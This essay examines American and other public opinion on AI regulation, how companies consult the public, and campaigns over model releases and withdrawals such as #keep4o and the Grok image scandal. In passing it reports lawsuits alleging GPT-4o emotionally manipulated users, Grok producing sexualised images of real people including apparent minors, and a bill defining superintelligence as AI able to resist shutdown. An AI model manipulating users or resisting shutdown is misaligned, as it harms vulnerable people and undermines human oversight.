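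The briefing somewhat favored the proposal by comparing its tests to those for new drugs and by listing several harms from AI before the arguments. Participants came from panels that anyone can join. Almost no one answered "don't know" to the final question, so some of the 79% may have been leaning rather than convinced. On a separate acceptability scale, 70% rated the proposal above the midpoint.

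The proposal covered AI that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or food stamps. Someone who wants lending software tested might not want the same for a general-purpose chatbot, though most people probably wouldn't think the more powerful system needs less testing. The programme's summary, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reports similar support for government audits of decision-making systems already in use (78%) and for making companies tell the government how they trained such systems (74%).

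A successor survey, Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026*, also asked about regulating large-scale AI programs, among other proposals, in competitive states and congressional districts. In nearly all of these places, two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans supported every proposal. These are the voters candidates most need to win over, though voters can support a proposal without treating it as a priority.

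### Pauses and superintelligence

Polls on pausing AI development bear more directly on frontier companies, and many come from organisations with a stake in the answer. Verasight, a survey company that does not appear to have such a stake, questioned 1,509 adults in July and August 2025 for *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. It asked about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until "stronger regulations are in place", and attributed the idea to "some experts". Of the respondents, 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure.

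Two advocacy polls produced almost the same level of support:

- The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development.
- Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found 68% support in September 2026 for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written rules, and ban superintelligence outright. It defines superintelligence as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist being shut down.

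The sponsors' politics probably did not create these majorities, since a commercial pollster got much the same result, but the wording may have helped create them. All three versions of the pause end once a reassuring condition is met, such as new rules or proof of safety. Verasight's question mentions no costs, such as slower medical research or a lead for Chinese companies. Attributing the idea to experts also lends it authority, even though many experts disagree. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a pause with a ban, so someone who wants only one has to accept or reject both.

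Support for a ban looks weaker when people have a middle option. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or leaving companies alone. This is also an advocacy poll, and people often choose a moderate answer between two extremes. But the result helps correct headlines such as the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which combines regulation and prohibition, two demands that voters may well want to keep apart.

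The same problem arises with international rules. The Program for Public Consultation found in March 2024 that American voters, after a balanced briefing, favoured working towards an international agency for large-scale AI projects. Yet Americans in the conjoint experiment had no preference between international and national rules. People may accept an international agency if one is proposed without thinking it better than a national one. Support for a pause may be similar. It shows that most people would accept one, but not that they would choose it over strict testing while development continued.

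### How firm these opinions are

The most familiar objection to such polls is agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever the questioner proposes. Forced-choice questions avoid it because respondents choose between options instead of agreeing with a statement. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred speed with a risk of mistakes. Few people would choose to get something wrong, so the question exaggerates the majority. The conjoint experiment describes both objectives in neutral terms and still finds a preference for safety. Among Americans, the split is around 65 to 35, assuming the two objectives coincided as often in the US as elsewhere. Agreement bias may inflate the majorities in other polls, but it cannot explain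 that result.

Some people also make up an opinion on the spot because an interviewer asks for one. Rates of "don't know" give a rough idea of how many have no view. In Pew's 2024 survey, 33% of adults were unsure whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, compared with 9% of experts. But only 16% of adults were unsure whether government regulation would go too far or not far enough, compared with 21% of experts. A different national survey in Stanford HAI's report asked a similar question about federal regulation. About a third of people were unsure, while 41% said it would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far. More people worried about too little regulation than too much in all 50 states, but surveys differ on whether they are a majority.

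Most people also know little about the companies or the technology. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions, including one that required identifying Anthropic as an AI company, and only about 23% of respondents got all three right. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the demand for safety, because better-informed respondents preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else and supported regulation more. About 39% of respondents failed a fairly demanding attention check, and excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger.

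Aggregate opinion has also been fairly steady from one survey to the next, which we would not expect if people were making up their answers on the spot. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed views without deep partisan division, much as it had in 2022. The Next Web (2026) reported that in both Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Over the same period, the share without confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%.

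The overall figure can stay steady even when each party's views change, however. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By March 2025, with Donald Trump in office, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate it, compared with 36% of Democrats. The questions were not identical, but Republicans seem to have gone from being the less trusting party to the more trusting one. If so, opinions on who should regulate AI depend partly on who is in the White House, and someone who wants stricter rules today might oppose them after the next election. To test this, researchers would have to question the same people several times instead of polling a new sample each time.

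None of these surveys asked about an actual release. A fair question about GPT-6 Astra would have to explain both the limits OpenAI put on the model and the outside concerns it left unresolved. The answers might well favour OpenAI, since holding back the riskiest abilities is close to the middle course that voters chose in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Americans seem to disagree more clearly with current US policy, which lets companies launch such models without passing anyone else's test, than with any decision a company has made.

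## Whether people object to the decision or to who made it

Americans who tell pollsters they want outside bodies to test AI may expect those bodies to make safer choices, think that no company should judge its own product, or distrust the people who run these companies. They would give the same answer for any of these reasons, but each reason calls for a different remedy.

### Three grievances

A grievance about the outcome is an objection to what the company decided, such as releasing a dangerous model. A grievance about procedure is an objection to how the company decided, such as in private and without consulting anyone. Distrust is an objection to the deciders, whom people may see as greedy or reckless whatever procedure they follow. Each explanation predicts a different response when only the outcome, the procedure or the deciders change.

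| Main grievance | What should reduce opposition | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | The company changes its decision | It consults people, then does what it had planned |
| The procedure | The company consults people, even if the decision stays the same | It changes the decision, again in private |
| The deciders | People with a better reputation make the same decision | The same executives hold more consultations |

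If people object because they were excluded from the decision, consulting them should reduce opposition even when the company goes ahead as planned. This prediction matters most to companies, because consulting people usually costs less than cancelling a launch.

People often object both to a decision and to how it was made. Some of the users who wanted GPT-4o back, for example, were angry about losing the model and about having no choice. People who dislike a result may also conclude that the process was unfair. Researchers therefore can't separate the two objections just by asking people why they are angry, and need experiments that vary the outcome and the procedure separately.

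### Fair procedures and favourable outcomes

Tom Tyler and other psychologists who study procedural fairness argue that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they think the authority acted fairly. Fairness here includes voice (a chance to state one's view), consistency (an absence of bias) and dignity (respectful treatment). But most of their research concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant someone a building permit. Releasing an AI model is more like setting a policy, because it affects many people at once.

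Swedish political scientists tested the theory on policy decisions in 27 experiments. In 18 of them, people read about an imaginary decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. The researchers varied who decided (experts, elected politicians or voters in a referendum) or how they decided. In the other nine, school classes received real money, about $290 each on average, to give to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers asked everyone beforehand which outcome they preferred, so they knew who had won and who had lost. Afterwards, people rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, both on seven-point scales.

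The first experiment, with 312 adults, illustrates the calculation. The researchers converted the scales to run from 0 to 1. Perceived fairness was 0.285 higher when voters decided by referendum than when school administrators did. A full-scale rise in perceived fairness was associated with a 0.378 rise in acceptance, so the referendum added 0.285 × 0.378 ≈ 0.108 to acceptance by seeming fairer. A tiny opposing effect reduced the referendum's total effect to 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome added 0.397. On the original scale, a referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 points and a favourable outcome raised it by about 2.4.

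In a simple average across all 27 experiments, the effect on acceptance is about 0.04 for the procedure and 0.33 for the outcome. The researchers describe the outcome effect as about twice as strong, which understates the difference in their own figures. In 25 of the experiments, people also judged the process fairer when they got what they wanted. A losing side's complaint about the process is therefore weak evidence that the process caused its anger.

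In one experiment that came especially close to consultation without power, experts decided how to spend money, and only some of the 118 students could discuss the options first. The discussion raised perceived fairness by a full point out of seven, but it raised acceptance by less than a tenth of a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so few students, the researchers could have missed an effect of half a point. In another experiment, the organisers rigged a class vote by making students vote again when the organisers' preferred option lost. Acceptance was 0.8 points higher when the organisers didn't interfere. These results suggest that manipulating a decision lowers acceptance more than a chance to speak raises it.

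Most of the participants were high-school students, so the researchers ran a further experiment on 1,001 Swedish adults about a proposed ban on begging, which was politically controversial at the time. Deciding by referendum rather than by council had no detectable effect on acceptance, whereas a favourable outcome raised it by 2.5 points.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that exclusion is the main cause of opposition, though they may not transfer fully to AI. Teachers, officials, politicians or voters made the decisions, not companies that stood to profit from them. The experiments also measured reactions to single decisions, and fair procedures could build trust over years without making any one decision much easier to accept.

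Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether procedure matters more when the stakes are high. In a survey experiment in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, acceptance did not generally depend on who decided, but people wanted more direct control when their core interests were at stake. In survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, giving the public a voice made no difference when the issue was important to people. Someone who expects AI to take their job might demand a say and still reject the result.

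How politicians respond to the public may matter more than which body decides. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and colleagues found that listening to citizens and explaining a decision increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did. But the benefit depended on citizens believing that politicians had paid attention, and people who disliked the policy rarely believed they had. Consultation is therefore least likely to persuade people who oppose a company's decision, even though they are the ones it most needs to win over.

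The evidence specific to AI also suggests that outcomes matter more than who decides. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the choice between safety and innovation affected people's preferences about four times as much as the choice between government and company rules. However, participants were choosing between proposed rules, which is easier than accepting a decision they had opposed.

### The case for stealth democracy

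People may also care who governs them without wanting to govern. *Stealth Democracy*, a 2002 book by the American political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, draws on a national survey and focus groups to argue that most people don't care about most policies and will happily leave them to someone else. It argues that they want decision-makers who understand ordinary people and don't use their position to enrich themselves. The title refers to stealth aircraft because, on this view, people want democratic procedures to exist but to stay out of sight most of the time.

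The argument explains why about two-thirds of Americans wanted ordinary citizens to have more influence at the expense of elected officials, even though people also made clear that they would rather not be much involved themselves. According to Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, people want this influence mainly to check self-serving decision-makers. According to Levine's *who wants to deliberate?*, this implies that people would most like to be governed by trustworthy elites with no stake in the outcome. Failing that, they would use referendums to restrain corrupt elites. Their last choice is participation that takes a lot of talk and work.

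If this is right, inviting people to a workshop on AI would do little to reassure them, but removing the decision-makers' financial stake might help a lot. Executives at AI companies are far from disinterested, because a successful launch can make them richer.

People may not dislike taking part as much as the theory implies. Levine discusses a national survey and an experiment by Michael Neblo and colleagues, who found that willingness to deliberate was much more widespread than the theory predicts, particularly among people put off by ordinary party politics. Some people may avoid politics because they dislike the politics on offer. However, Neblo's team offered people a chance to discuss policy with their own member of Congress, which is more attractive than filling in a company's questionnaire.

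*Stealth Democracy Revisited* examines another of the theory's claims, that people want to defer to unelected experts. In polls about AI, this preference looks real but limited. When CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked young Americans in 2026 who should set the rules for AI, 36% chose an independent expert body, 40% chose the federal government, and 8% wanted no regulation.

### Trust in AI companies and their leaders

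The same survey asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. According to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*, a majority distrusted each one, from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir. About 76% distrusted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, gives 69% for Sam Altman of OpenAI.

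These figures probably exaggerate how many people have a firm view. Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust add up to 100%, so respondents don't seem to have had a "not sure" option. Someone who had never heard of Amodei might reasonably have answered "don't trust".

The two men ranked in the opposite order in another poll. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a May survey of 1,566 registered voters of all ages. Negative views of Amodei exceeded positive ones by 33 points, compared with 51 points for Altman. Age or question wording could explain the difference between the polls, but that difference is a good reason not to treat either poll as a judgment on how each man runs his company.

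The voters in the Veleonis survey also distinguished between companies. Their net ratings of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were negative by 20 to 42 points, while those of Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon were positive by an average of 20 points. Google also trains frontier models, and its own leaders decide when to release them, so a dislike of private decision-making would apply to it as much as to OpenAI. People are therefore probably rating products they know, such as search. But only 10% named Google as the company they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, the highest share for any company, and 59% chose none of the eight or were unsure. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, so it has an interest in presenting trust as a problem for the industry.

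In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people more directly whether the deciders were on their side. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that only 5% of 1,397 adults thought the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% thought they did not. Respondents could also say that they didn't know enough to judge, and nearly half took neither side. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would expect such suspicion of the deciders, although many people evidently haven't formed a view of them. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found that 76% thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI, up slightly from 73% a year earlier, so people have a complaint about procedure as well.

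Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported in October that about three in five Britons also had an unfavourable view of AI companies. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Both industries have survived for decades with poor reputations and plenty of customers, and AI companies may be able to do the same. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries about privacy and trust.

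Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don’t trust it* reports that just 4% of people surveyed by Australia's national privacy regulator considered AI companies trustworthy, compared with 3% for social media companies. Frontier AI companies seem to have inherited much of this distrust from the wider technology industry. If so, it is weak evidence about how they make release decisions.

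Amodei made a similar argument in August 2026, replying on X to the investor Gavin Baker, who had said that Amodei's warnings about AI were helping to fuel a public backlash, especially against data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to exploit them. He added that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. If people distrust the industry because it has not helped them, a more open process would not be enough to win them over.

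Baker's explanation has support within the industry. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports that Altman called Amodei's warnings about jobs "fear-based marketing". The warnings may well make people more afraid of AI, but they don't easily explain why young Americans distrust executives with very different messages. Amodei has an interest in playing down the effect of his warnings, and investors stand to gain from quieter executives.

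Amodei's proposed remedy would go beyond consultation. Diario TI's *Dario Amodei admite que la industria de la IA aún no cumple* reports that, in a June essay, he called for mandatory independent tests of the most advanced models and for government power to block unacceptably risky deployments. This would suit people who don't trust companies to judge themselves, but only if they trust whoever judges the companies instead. In the Veleonis survey, 58% of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI, yet 83% did not trust Congress to regulate it responsibly. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied to Amodei that wealthy industry groups often get governments to write rules in their favour. Anyone who agrees with Sacks could distrust a government regulator as much as a company.

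### Attempts to let the public in

AI companies have consulted the public mainly about how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trained its model, Claude, partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model used to criticise and revise its own answers. The organisers asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population, to help write an alternative. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave on an online platform called Polis, and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements.

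The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution and trained a model on it. They trained a second model on principles Anthropic's staff had written. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests. When Anthropic trained Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the public constitution, on respecting the needs of people with disabilities, but it did not adopt the whole document. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

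The participants had real influence over an experimental model but very little over the product. The researchers tested how the two models behaved, but not whether the exercise made anyone more willing to accept Anthropic's decisions.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and said from the start that the experiments would not bind the company. The teams recruited their own participants and tried methods such as online deliberation and mapping people's values. OpenAI then set up a small team to build on their work. In August 2025 the company compared the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages in response, which is more than many consultations achieve, but OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on.

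Meta's community forums involved more discussion. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small online groups, questioned experts and then rated proposals, such as whether a chatbot should be able to use a user's past conversations. A second forum in 2024 asked around 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents. Meta received a detailed record of informed opinion but did not have to act on it.

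Stanford surveyed participants before and after they deliberated, so it could measure how their opinions of AI changed. This was the closest any of these company exercises came to measuring acceptance. But someone can become more positive about chatbots after a weekend of briefings without becoming more willing to accept a Meta decision they dislike. The forums also reached only a tiny share of Meta's users, and they could affect acceptance among the rest only if those users heard about them and believed they mattered.

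Citizens' assemblies are more independent of the companies, since a public body or charity usually runs them. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected people over three weekends in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. They made recommendations about AI for European leaders, who did not have to follow them. During the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data convened an 11-member People's Panel, which attended public events around the summit and wrote recommendations for government, industry and others. Particular laws or company decisions are hard to trace to either group, and neither exercise tested whether the wider public became more accepting of decisions about AI.

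None of these exercises let participants decide whether to release a model or where to set a safety threshold. Anthropic's largest recent effort was an opinion survey that YouGov conducted for it in late 2025. It asked 50 times as many people as in 2023 but did not give them more power. According to Diario TI, only 15% of the 51,993 participants trusted AI companies to decide how the technology should be developed and used. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing that result.

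### Consultation for show

Critics say that consulting people without giving them power lets companies claim public support for decisions they have already made. The planner Sherry Arnstein made the classic version of this argument in 1969. She ranked forms of participation on a ladder and classed consultation as "tokenism", because officials can listen and then do as they like. By her standard, nearly every form of public participation AI companies have tried is tokenism. Governments face the same charge, as the British government did over GM Nation?, its 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops.

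The criticism is strongest when a company promises influence it doesn't intend to give. The rigged class vote in Sweden suggests that people who notice will resent it. The criticism is weaker when the organisers are open about the limits, because even advisory exercises can uncover problems that staff have missed, as Anthropic's did with the principle on disability. If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, many people would prefer a trustworthy regulator to a seat on a panel, which makes Arnstein's ladder a poor guide to what people want.

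A company could cheaply test whether consultation reduces opposition. Before a launch, it could consult a representative group about a real choice, such as which users should get a model's riskiest abilities. Independent researchers would then describe the decision to a random sample of the public and tell only half of them, truthfully, about the consultation. If that half accepted the decision more readily, exclusion would be part of the reason people object. The researchers could also describe another decision, one where the group had changed the company's mind. This would show whether people respond to the group being consulted or only to it having power over the outcome.

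## How the public has contested model releases and withdrawals

The best-documented public campaign about a single AI model opposed the withdrawal of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and kept it as the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT, for 451 days. When the company removed it without warning in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o and got it back within days. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, and an even more active campaign failed to reverse the decision.

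### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI provided no deprecation period, the time a company usually keeps an old product running after announcing its end. As soon as an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared and saved conversations opened in GPT-5.

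Thousands of users posted protests within hours. Many missed GPT-4o's personality, but MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) also lists ordinary product complaints, such as overly short replies and usage limits that people reached too quickly. On 8 August, Sam Altman told users on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August, it was back in the menu for all paying users, whose plans started at $20 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users did not get it back.

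Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* also quotes his admission that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for their work "was a mistake". The decision was easy to reverse because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for software developers and the angriest customers included monthly subscribers.

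Users who selected the restored GPT-4o sometimes got answers from a different model. In late September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure. Users started another petition, asking the company to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o.

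On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had used the August feedback to make newer models warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Developers could still reach some versions through the API, which lets other software use a model. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) puts the end of that access in January 2027.

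The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice before withdrawing GPT-4o. One petition called the 0.1% usage figure unfair, because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and free users could not choose GPT-4o. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) calculated that even 0.1% of 800 million users would be 800,000 people.

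ITHome's Chinese report *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the continuing campaign to save GPT-4o. The main petition dates from April 2025, before the first withdrawal, but passed 20,000 signatures only after the January announcement. It had 23,930 by 11 October 2026. On 28 February, just over 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and brought several hundred paper cranes.

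Campaigners asked for less as their chances of winning fell. Some asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that other people could run it. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation repeated this demand and said OpenAI should at least promise not to delete the weights. According to ITHome, the company has not responded.

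Users have since petitioned against another withdrawal. According to the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), OpenAI announced on 10 November 2026 that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes a month later. The petition asks the company to keep the standard mode as an option alongside its replacement. OpenAI's notice periods had grown from none in August 2025 to 15 days and then to a month, but users still objected.

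### What the protesters asked for

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the first wave of protest, using 1,482 English-language posts on X from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post for different kinds of dependence. About 13% expressed dependence on GPT-4o as a tool, for example in creative work, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Some posts did both, and 59% received none of the study's codes. Most posts did not express the grief for a lost companion that drew the most press attention.

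Lai then looked at whether people who complained about losing a choice were more likely to claim rights, using a computer to search the posts for phrases about lost choice and phrases about rights, consent and having a say. Claims of rights appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice in any form and 14.9% of the rest, a risk ratio of about 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts that described the loss explicitly or in coercive terms, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). Language of grief and friendship was not significantly more common in those posts (ratio 1.12, 0.64 to 1.96).

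The doubling in rights claims rests on only 72 posts that described the loss of choice in explicit or coercive terms. Of these, 31 used words such as "forced" or "imposed", and about half of those 31 claimed rights. The other 41 described the loss in plainer terms, and only 14.6% of them claimed rights, almost the same rate as among posts that hardly mentioned choice. Accounts wrote about four posts each on average, so a few prolific users could account for much of the pattern, but the formula for the intervals treats every post as independent.

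Even with more posts, this design could not show that removing the choice caused people to claim rights. Everyone in the sample had seen OpenAI withdraw the model, so there was no comparison group that had lost GPT-4o gradually or with an option to keep it. People may also use the word "forced" because they already think of model choice as a right. The two measures use different phrases but overlap in meaning, since "you took away my choice" is nearly the same complaint as "I have a right to choose". Lai acknowledges that these are associations, so the abstract's description of lost choice as a "key catalyst" is too strong.

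A later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), followed the movement for eight months. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, up to the end of March 2026, and 57,419 of them were clear enough to classify. Wu wrote the categories, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the disputed one, sorted the posts.

The most common theme was trust in OpenAI and its response, at 15.3% of posts, followed by users' experiences with GPT-4o at 14.9%. Another 9.7% were mainly about user rights and AI governance, and 6.7% were about how OpenAI had managed the transition. Nearly a quarter did not fit any theme.

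About 48% of the posts (27,560) contained a demand and so count as contestation. The table shows what people demanded. A post could contain more than one demand.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Explanation and accountability from OpenAI | 46.3% |
| Continued or restored access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| An end to switching and other changes to the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| More control over which model they use | 19.8% |
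| Fair notice, time to migrate and an adequate replacement | 11.6% |
| Compensation or similar redress | 1.1% |

More people therefore asked OpenAI to answer for its conduct than asked for the model itself. Of the posts that explained why GPT-4o should stay, 29% appealed to users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision, while 37% appealed to trust in the model or the continuity of a relationship with it.

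These percentages are provisional. Wu had checked the coding of reasons on only 200 posts, with one human coder, and had not yet checked the themes or demands in the same way. The sample also includes only people who chose to use a campaign hashtag, and they averaged almost ten posts each. If Clubic's figure of 800,000 daily users is roughly right, the posters were equivalent to less than 1% of daily users.

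The two withdrawals are also a rough test of whether users cared more about the outcome or the procedure. In August, OpenAI gave no notice but reversed its decision. In early 2026, it gave two weeks' notice and an explanation but kept to its decision, and posting reached its highest level of the period. We would expect this if the outcome mattered more, as it did in the Swedish experiments. But the increase may have had other causes, because the movement was better organised by then and many members thought two weeks' notice broke Altman's promise.

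### Warmth and its costs

Many users thought the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by giving three OpenAI models the same scripted conversations about topics such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. An automated judge scored 2,100 replies on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini averaged 8.83, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

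The change users reported may still have been real. The researchers tested the smallest of the GPT-5 models, not the one most paying subscribers were using, and a rubric on which every model scores nearly nine out of ten may miss differences in humour or style. People had also built up a shared history with GPT-4o that scripted conversations could not reproduce. More troubling, in a scenario where a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

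Some families had much more serious complaints, and several sued OpenAI starting in August 2025. Seven lawsuits filed together that November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. Clubic reports that the company faces wrongful-death claims involving people who had discussed their suicidal plans with the model at length. OpenAI therefore faced two groups with opposing grievances about the same quality. Its January announcement did not mention the lawsuits, so it is unclear whether they influenced the withdrawal.

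### Models that most people never received

Withholding a model usually takes nothing away from people who are already using it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of the public. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but kept its advanced cyber functions for selected testers. Its later decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra also left existing accounts unchanged. The suspension of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, for about 18 days in June 2026 is closer to the GPT-4o case because users lost access to a model they already had, although only temporarily.

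The groups with the most obvious reasons to object to limited access are small and well organised. A security company without access may fear that its competitors will find flaws faster. A government may want to know what a model could do to its banks or hospitals before attackers have something similar. Advocates of open models object in principle to a company deciding who can use such a powerful tool. Firms and governments can privately demand access or information from the developer, which is the kind of quiet politics that Culpepper describes. An ordinary subscriber would have little reason to object, except perhaps when a cyber safeguard blocks legitimate work.

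None of these restrictions seems to have prompted a mass campaign like Keep4o, though there is no comparable count of posts or demands. People may have approved of the restrictions, which would fit the polls in which Americans favoured testing and safe deployment, or few may have heard of models they could not use.

The case for open models may attract little support, judging by the Keep4o campaign. By October 2026, the petition to release GPT-4o's weights for non-commercial research had 472 signatures, about one for every 50 on the petition to keep the model in ChatGPT. The Austrian-led coalition argued that publishing the weights was safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in 2024. The same argument would count against publishing Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity.

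### Sexualised images made with Grok

The Grok dispute began in late December 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI let people on X use its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or almost naked. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly beneath the original picture. Some images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

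Women who found altered pictures of themselves complained in public, and politicians in several countries took up their complaints within days. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims because it turned an abusive feature into a premium one. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. X then said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on the network to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

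Officials could act quickly because they did not have to decide how dangerous advanced AI is in general. Many countries already had laws against child abuse images and sharing intimate pictures without consent, and Britain and the European Union had laws on the duties of online platforms. The evidence was public, and it was obvious which company was responsible. Pi and colleagues found that people tend to win a remedy under these conditions.

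### Who is hurt, and whether they can leave

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit" (leaving a deteriorating service) and "voice" (complaining in the hope of changing it). People have more reason to complain when they can't easily leave. The cases differ in how easily people can leave, who is hurt, and how visible the harm is.

| Case | Who is hurt | How visible it is | Whether they can leave |
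|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's withdrawal | Attached or dependent users | Visible mainly through their own testimony | Partly |
| Restricted models | Organisations and researchers without access | Mostly hidden | They can use other models, though perhaps less capable ones |
| Grok's images | People in the pictures, whether or not they use Grok | Public and easy to document | No, because leaving X does not stop others from editing their photographs |

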